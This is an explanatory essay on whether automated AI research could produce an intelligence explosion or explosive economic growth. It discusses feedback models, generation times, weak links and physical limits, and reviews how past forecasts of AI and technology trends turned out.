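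Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations, and efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also assumes that AI research has the same mix of task lengths as METR's software tests, and that length alone decides whether AI can do a task. The recent systems METR tested did badly on work that calls for judgment, even when they could do long tasks of other kinds. If such work is a lasting part of research, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than he estimates.

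### Experiments as a limit

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Suppose research output depends equally on labour and experiments, so that doubling both doubles output. If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling labour raises output by a factor of only 2^0.5, which in effect halves λ. In the explosive case above, λ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while β stays at 0.6, so the feedback exponent changes from 0.2 to −0.2 and growth slows instead of exploding. However, if better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for each experiment as fast as they reduce the computing power needed for AI labour, researchers can run more experiments each year on the same hardware, and the explosive case returns.

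Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One of their two models implied that labour could readily replace computing power, and the other implied that it hardly could. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of its researchers, lists shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the things that could end an acceleration. The researchers did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

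### Ord's test for a singularity

Jones's equation uses a power of A, so any faster-than-exponential growth in it has a finite-time singularity. Ord tests other growth laws by adding up the time each small step from the present level to infinity would take. A singularity occurs only if the total is finite.

Adding up the doubling times shows that a small change in how the growth rate depends on A can determine whether there is a singularity. If the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A, so that A increases at a speed proportional to A·log A, the doubling times fall roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum has no limit, so growth is doubly exponential but there is no singularity. If the growth rate is instead proportional to the square of the logarithm, the times fall roughly like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These add up to about 1.64, so there is a singularity.

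Ord thinks total research progress could be proportional to A·log A, where A is the number of AI researchers, if each becomes slightly more productive as the total grows because they can use one another's results. He adds that even a little duplication or difficulty in finding ideas would make growth depart from this pattern.

The test depends on how A grows all the way to infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot settle it. For example, if monthly growth starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points each month, A never becomes infinite, although the first few months might look like the start of a hyperbola.

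### Why the length of each round matters

These equations treat feedback as continuous, whereas developers have to design, train and test an AI system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Suppose A starts at 2 and each yearly round adds A squared. A is 6 after one year, 42 after two, 1,806 after three and about 3.3 million after four. A grows extremely fast but is finite in every year, because it has gone through a finite number of rounds that each added a finite amount. Under the continuous version of the same law, A becomes infinite after six months.

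Ord shows that a singularity in discrete rounds requires generation times that add up to a finite total and gains that add up without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on shrink too slowly, so even enormous gains in each round can't produce a singularity. If the times are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on, adding the same fixed amount in every round is enough.

Solomonoff's computers, whose doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, meet both conditions. The result changes if a round can't be shorter than some minimum:

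| Shortest possible round | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years | Growth from then on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | | |
| 1 month | 64 times | 262,144 times | 4,096-fold a year |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 4-fold a year |

With any minimum, growth accelerates at first and then becomes exponential. How dangerous or useful that exponential is depends on the minimum.

Solomonoff also assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of research, which has not been true of chips. The industry doubled its research effort about every ten years while chip density doubled every two, so each doubling of density took about 15% more effort than the last. With that correction, and ignoring duplicated effort, Solomonoff's doublings take 2, 1.15, 0.66 years and so on, and the singularity comes after 4.7 years instead of 4. For chips, the rising difficulty of research is therefore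 a smaller obstacle than the time needed to build factories and equipment.

According to Ord, a round of AI improvement can take seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for a better training method, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. The shortest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes. He considers it highly unlikely that the time per round can approach zero. In the path he finds most plausible, growth starts out exponential at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles into a much faster exponential, and then levels off.

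Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration on its own: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The two hardware loops are more likely to sustain acceleration, but each round of feedback takes longer, so any acceleration from them could take much longer to build up.

### Energy and other physical limits

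AI might level off because it approaches the best possible use of its hardware, or because it lacks data on subjects that nobody has written down. Ord also notes that the solar system has only one star to supply energy, and that expansion beyond it would be slow. A civilization spreading at constant speed can reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outgrows. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) looks for limits on energy and information that would rule out runaway improvement.

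Physical limits leave room for a lot of growth, but fast growth would reach them within decades. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the economy grew by 30% a year and its energy use kept pace, it would use as much power as the Earth absorbs in about 33 years. More efficient machines would delay this, and computing can become more valuable without using more power. Still, hyperbolic economic growth can't last long once energy use also grows hyperbolically.

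### The case for explosive economic growth

The argument about AI research extends to the whole economy. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Jones and Tonetti list his report and a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu among the works that raise the possibility of explosive growth if AI automates both production and research.

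In today's economy, doubling the number of machines doesn't double output, because there are only so many people to work with them. If machines could do all the work, an economy could use its output to build more workers. With Jones and Tonetti's parameter values, an economy that invests 20% of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year grows by 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines did everything and became ten times as productive, capital would be worth a quarter of a year's output. Investing the same 20% would then produce growth of 0.2/0.25 − 0.05, or 75% a year. Further research would make the machines still more productive, so the growth rate would keep rising.

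Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) concludes that fully automating production would greatly raise growth even without automated research, while automating only research would speed up that transformation but might not cause it.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of feedback. Advances in one field of research help others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, explains that the researchers' main model assumes no bottlenecks, so slow progress on human tasks can't hold back the rest. They consider bottlenecks important, but find that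 growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. If the feedback is only just strong enough to cause an explosion, it may take many decades to show up in output.

### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had argued in the 2010s that tasks which resist automation can hold back growth however good machines become at everything else. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. Their effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which here measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If AI did tasks that now account for a share s of the economy's costs, and did them infinitely well, output would be multiplied by:

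(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks done infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all paid work (a third of costs) | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| Nearly everything (95% of costs) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinitely good AI on 95% of the economy raises output by less than a factor of four. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit, whatever share of the economy AI covers. Much of the disagreement between models of explosive growth therefore comes from the value chosen for σ. Tadepalli's simulations used values from 0 to 0.83 for tasks within AI research.

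Jones and Tonetti also simulated automation over time. If machines throughout the economy keep improving at their past pace, US growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In this second case, the feedback exponent is 1.06 and initial growth is 4.2%. With those values, the simple power equation gives a singularity after about 22 years, but in the simulation it takes nearly 40 because the economy must first automate its weak links. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year in both cases.

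These simulations are preliminary, and the data behind them are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950. They then calculated that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate was twice the true rate, that gap could be as small as 0.1 points. The fast case also starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate since then, so the economy has not yet entered it.

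The long record gives some support to the weak-links argument. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that US growth stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. But computers never did most of that deciding, so their record is a poor guide to machines that could. Jones considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, though he expects weak links to delay the acceleration.

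Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's work, points out that organizations and laws can be weak links too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. This is a good reason to expect hospitals, courts and builders to change slowly. It applies less to research inside an AI company, where a few thousand people who already use the technology can reorganize their own work. AI could therefore improve explosively for some time while the economy grew at an ordinary rate.

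### What would favour each side

The clearest evidence of a self-sustaining loop would be AI progress that kept accelerating after a company stopped adding staff and computing power. Companies are unlikely to run that experiment, so the next best evidence is how fast AI's efficiency grows compared with cumulative research effort, including AI's own work. If efficiency keeps more than doubling each time cumulative research effort doubles, Jones's equation points to hyperbolic growth. If efficiency grows by less than that, the loop needs more and more computing power to maintain its pace. Tadepalli estimates that knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his two conditions hold, more than all the other inputs together.

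Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long they take to train each new system, because these generation times would show whether acceleration is about to end. Times that kept falling by a constant percentage would be evidence for continued acceleration, while times that levelled off at several months would be evidence for fast exponential growth.

In Jones and Tonetti's slower case, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people, so total output is a poor guide to which will happen. The way spending is divided among tasks could be a better guide. If weak links limit growth, automated work will become so cheap that it takes a shrinking share of spending, and more money will go to the tasks that still need people. Explosive growth would instead require machines to keep taking over those tasks, including building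 more machines, chip factories and power stations.

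## How earlier extrapolations turned out

Growth theory does not settle how long AI will keep speeding up, but past forecasts offer some evidence. The population forecast for November 2026 was far too high. Many other forecasters have made the opposite mistake, expecting a slowdown that didn't come.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009 and 2019. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine of the eighteen volunteers took part, each rating the statements in a different random order. A second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. Years later, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019 in the same way.

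| Predictions for | Judges | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, on 108 predictions | 94% | 6% |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, on 147 predictions | 86% | 14% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | About 24% | About 65% |

Kurzweil's 94% combines 89 predictions he called "entirely correct" and 13 he called "essentially correct", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Part of the gap comes from how each side counted. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so a failed prediction was scored as half right. Vague wording favours Kurzweil when he judges his own predictions.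 Several predictions also restate Moore's law for different machines, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

The percentages also lack a benchmark, because nobody knows what share of such statements a sensible person predicting in 1999 would have got right. Armstrong thought even 30% was much better than chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment.

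The kinds of prediction that failed are more informative than the totals. The 34 volunteers who rated the 2019 list agreed unanimously on only five statements. They judged all five false, and each was about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. Kurzweil also expected carbon nanotube chips, which ordinary computers still don't use, and the complete disappearance of spinning disks. These errors concern which hardware people would use, so they provide little evidence about his curve, which measures how much calculation a dollar buys. He did better on software. One reader of Armstrong's results noted in 2020 that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good enough only in the previous few years, and that trends in the methods of 1999 would not have predicted them.

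His forecasts of social change had mixed results. The two statements that volunteers rated most accurate for 2019 were that an underclass would persist and that privacy would remain a major political issue. His predictions that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely were false in 2019 but came true in 2020 because of the pandemic. A price curve can show when a technology becomes affordable, but not whether people will want it. The technology for remote meetings and teaching had been available for about a decade, but most people had preferred to meet in person.

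### Human-level AI by 2029

Some readers suggested that Kurzweil's predictions are right but a decade too early, or that everything takes twice as long as he expects. He has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, so a ten-year delay would move it to 2039, and doubling the wait from 1999 would move it to 2059. AI now looks closer to his original schedule than either correction would suggest. In September 2026 he still stood by 2029, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

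Whether the forecast has already come true depends on the test used. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that two language models passed Alan Turing's proposed test of machine intelligence by convincing people that they were human. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman agreed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that no test is generally accepted.

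By late 2026 AI had met the conversational standard for human-level intelligence, but not the stricter standard of doing a skilled person's whole job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees on tasks from Epoch's work. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely, though uncertain, that the model could fully automate AI research. Kurzweil's date is still three years away, and it looks much more plausible than most of his predictions for 2019 did about three years beforehand.

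### Slowdowns that forecasters expected too early

The International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* is a well-known example of excessive caution. A. E. Hoekstra charted successive editions against what happened. As Astral Codex Ten describes the chart, each edition projected that the yearly growth of solar power would level off or even fall, and each year it kept growing at about the same rate. The agency presents its projections as scenarios based on government policies, not as forecasts, but people who used them as forecasts underestimated solar growth for years.

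United Nations projections of birth rates have a similar history. Where birth rates were falling steadily, the UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow, but it continued. The decline must eventually slow because birth rates can't fall below zero, and in South Korea it may have slowed last year. The logistic curve that put AI's time horizons near their ceiling in 2025 failed in the same way. In all three cases a limit existed, but the forecasters had little evidence that it was close.

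Evidence that solar power would keep growing would have had to come from the causes of its growth. Panels were still getting cheaper by about 10% a year, which was a reason to expect people to keep buying more of them.

### AI progress that outran the forecasts

In 2022, a tournament asked 169 people for forecasts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions settled so far. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI actually achieved.

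| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These are closer to one error than to four separate ones, because all four results reflect the same general advance in language models. The forecasters were too optimistic about physical equipment, as Kurzweil was. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 and $3.50 a kilogram respectively, but it cost $7.50. Correcting every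 technology forecast in the same direction would therefore be a mistake.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and even the median of their forecasts did not clearly beat it. This supports extrapolation over two or three years, though the rule did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. The tournament can't show whose long-range views to trust, because people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

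Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better on test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their median was seven points too high on a programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Their largest error was on the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains part of this error, but even tripling the correct figure, at the top of the growth rates that many of them assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion.

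Forecasts of AI's time horizon became outdated even faster. In January 2026, Cotra expected the horizon at 50% success to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, already longer than the trend since 2019 implied. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, Cotra's guess was over 100 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert surveyed in April and May expected the horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

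The same experts expect AGI in about 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals at almost all the non-physical tasks in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost. They underestimated AI's test scores, which is a reason to expect an earlier date, but how much earlier is unclear because doing well on tests is not the same as doing whole jobs.

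The wording of a forecasting question matters a lot, as one mathematical forecast shows. It concerns the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* (Reynolds) gives the medians for 2030 as 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians used several proof-checking programs to confirm that every step is valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most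 famous problem*).

The experts could still be technically right about 2030, because the survey counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. In the one case so far, the Poincaré conjecture, acceptance took seven years. The experts may therefore have given a low probability partly because of this rule, and not only because they doubted AI.

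That excuse is weaker for forecasts on the website Metaculus. An archived copy of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gives a median of December 2035, though only 17 people had made forecasts and the question was about an AI working independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, found a similar date on Metaculus just before the announcement. Many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so Mowshowitz thinks they really expected a somewhat earlier date, but still one well after 2026.

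### Why the airspeed record stopped rising

Some trends do stop. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, and each generation improved until it neared its limits. Kurzweil described the same pattern, a chain of S-curves, in computers. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h, reached with ramjets, since 1976. A faster aircraft would have needed another kind of engine, and no government or company wanted such an aircraft enough to pay for it and get it approved.

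An engineer could have calculated the ramjet's limit in advance, and an economist could have seen that nobody had much reason to exceed it, but neither could have learned this from the speed curve alone. In the 2000s, the speed of individual computer processors also levelled off, because faster chips produced more heat than they could shed. Buyers still wanted more computing power, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip, and total computing power kept growing. A limit on one technology ends the wider trend unless someone finds and pays for a way round it.

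### Expecting a trend to last as long again

When nobody understands a trend well enough to find its limit, Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has.

The rule follows from assuming that an observer arrives at a random point in the trend's life. There is then a 50% chance that the trend is still in its first half, in which case it will last at least as long again. The same reasoning works for other fractions. If a trend has lasted t years, it will end within the next x years only if it has already used up more than t/(t + x) of its life. The chance of that is:

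chance of ending within x years = x / (t + x)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so it has lasted seven years. The chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, as he says. The chance that it ends within the next seven years is 50%.

The result depends heavily on the starting date:

| Trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Even chance of lasting until |
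|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI progress since 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 2028 |
| Alexander's era since 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| Deep learning since 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 2040 |
| Electronic computing since 1944 | 82 years | 2% | 2108 |

All four descriptions are reasonable, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. It also predicts when a trend will change but not whether it will speed up or slow down, so the 22% is not the chance of a slowdown. AI progress sped up in 2024 and again in 2025–26, so the trend that began in 2019 has arguably ended already.

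The rule also assumes complete ignorance, so it treats a trend's total life as equally likely to be 1 to 10 years or 10 to 100. Forecasters know more than that about AI, including how many data centres companies are building and what they cost. Alexander agrees that understanding the causes is better, and uses the rule mainly to put the burden of proof on anyone who says that progress is about to stop. That is fair for short forecasts, but the rule gives the trend since 2019 only a 27% chance of lasting until Kurzweil's date of 2045, so it is little help to anyone extending a curve that far.

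Individual examples can't confirm or refute the rule. In 1976, after 73 years of powered flight, the rule would have given about a 1% chance that the airspeed record would stop rising within a year, but airspeed is a famous example because it stopped. A fair test would apply the rule to many trends at randomly chosen dates. The hindcasts of 62 technologies come closest, since they started from every possible date, but they measured the size of forecast errors, not how long trends last.

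### Do forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes?

Critics often suspect that people who predict a Singularity hope to live to see it. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. Each colleague's predicted date fell at about the time they would turn 70. Kevin Kelly later turned this pattern into the Maes–Garreau law, which says that people tend to place hopeful predictions about technology just before the end of their expected lives.

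The Maes-Garreau law holds that people tend to predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own expected lives. It was based on a handful of people at one university. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tested it on 95 predictions of human-level AI, drawn from a database of 257. The predicted dates were widely scattered, with many falling well before the end of the forecaster's expected life and many well after. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged, but it affected their comparison of experts with non-experts, not this test.

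Well-known predictions are just as scattered. Henry Adams expected thought to reach its limit by 2025 at the latest, when he would have been 187. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he would have been 84 at its end. Kurzweil's dates fit the suspicion better, since he will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, and he hopes that technology will greatly extend his life. But a forecaster aged 40 who expects something within 30 years will usually name a date within their own lifetime, whatever their motives. For the law to hold, older forecasters would have to name nearer dates than younger ones do. Even then, the pattern would show only that they were biased, not that their dates were wrong.
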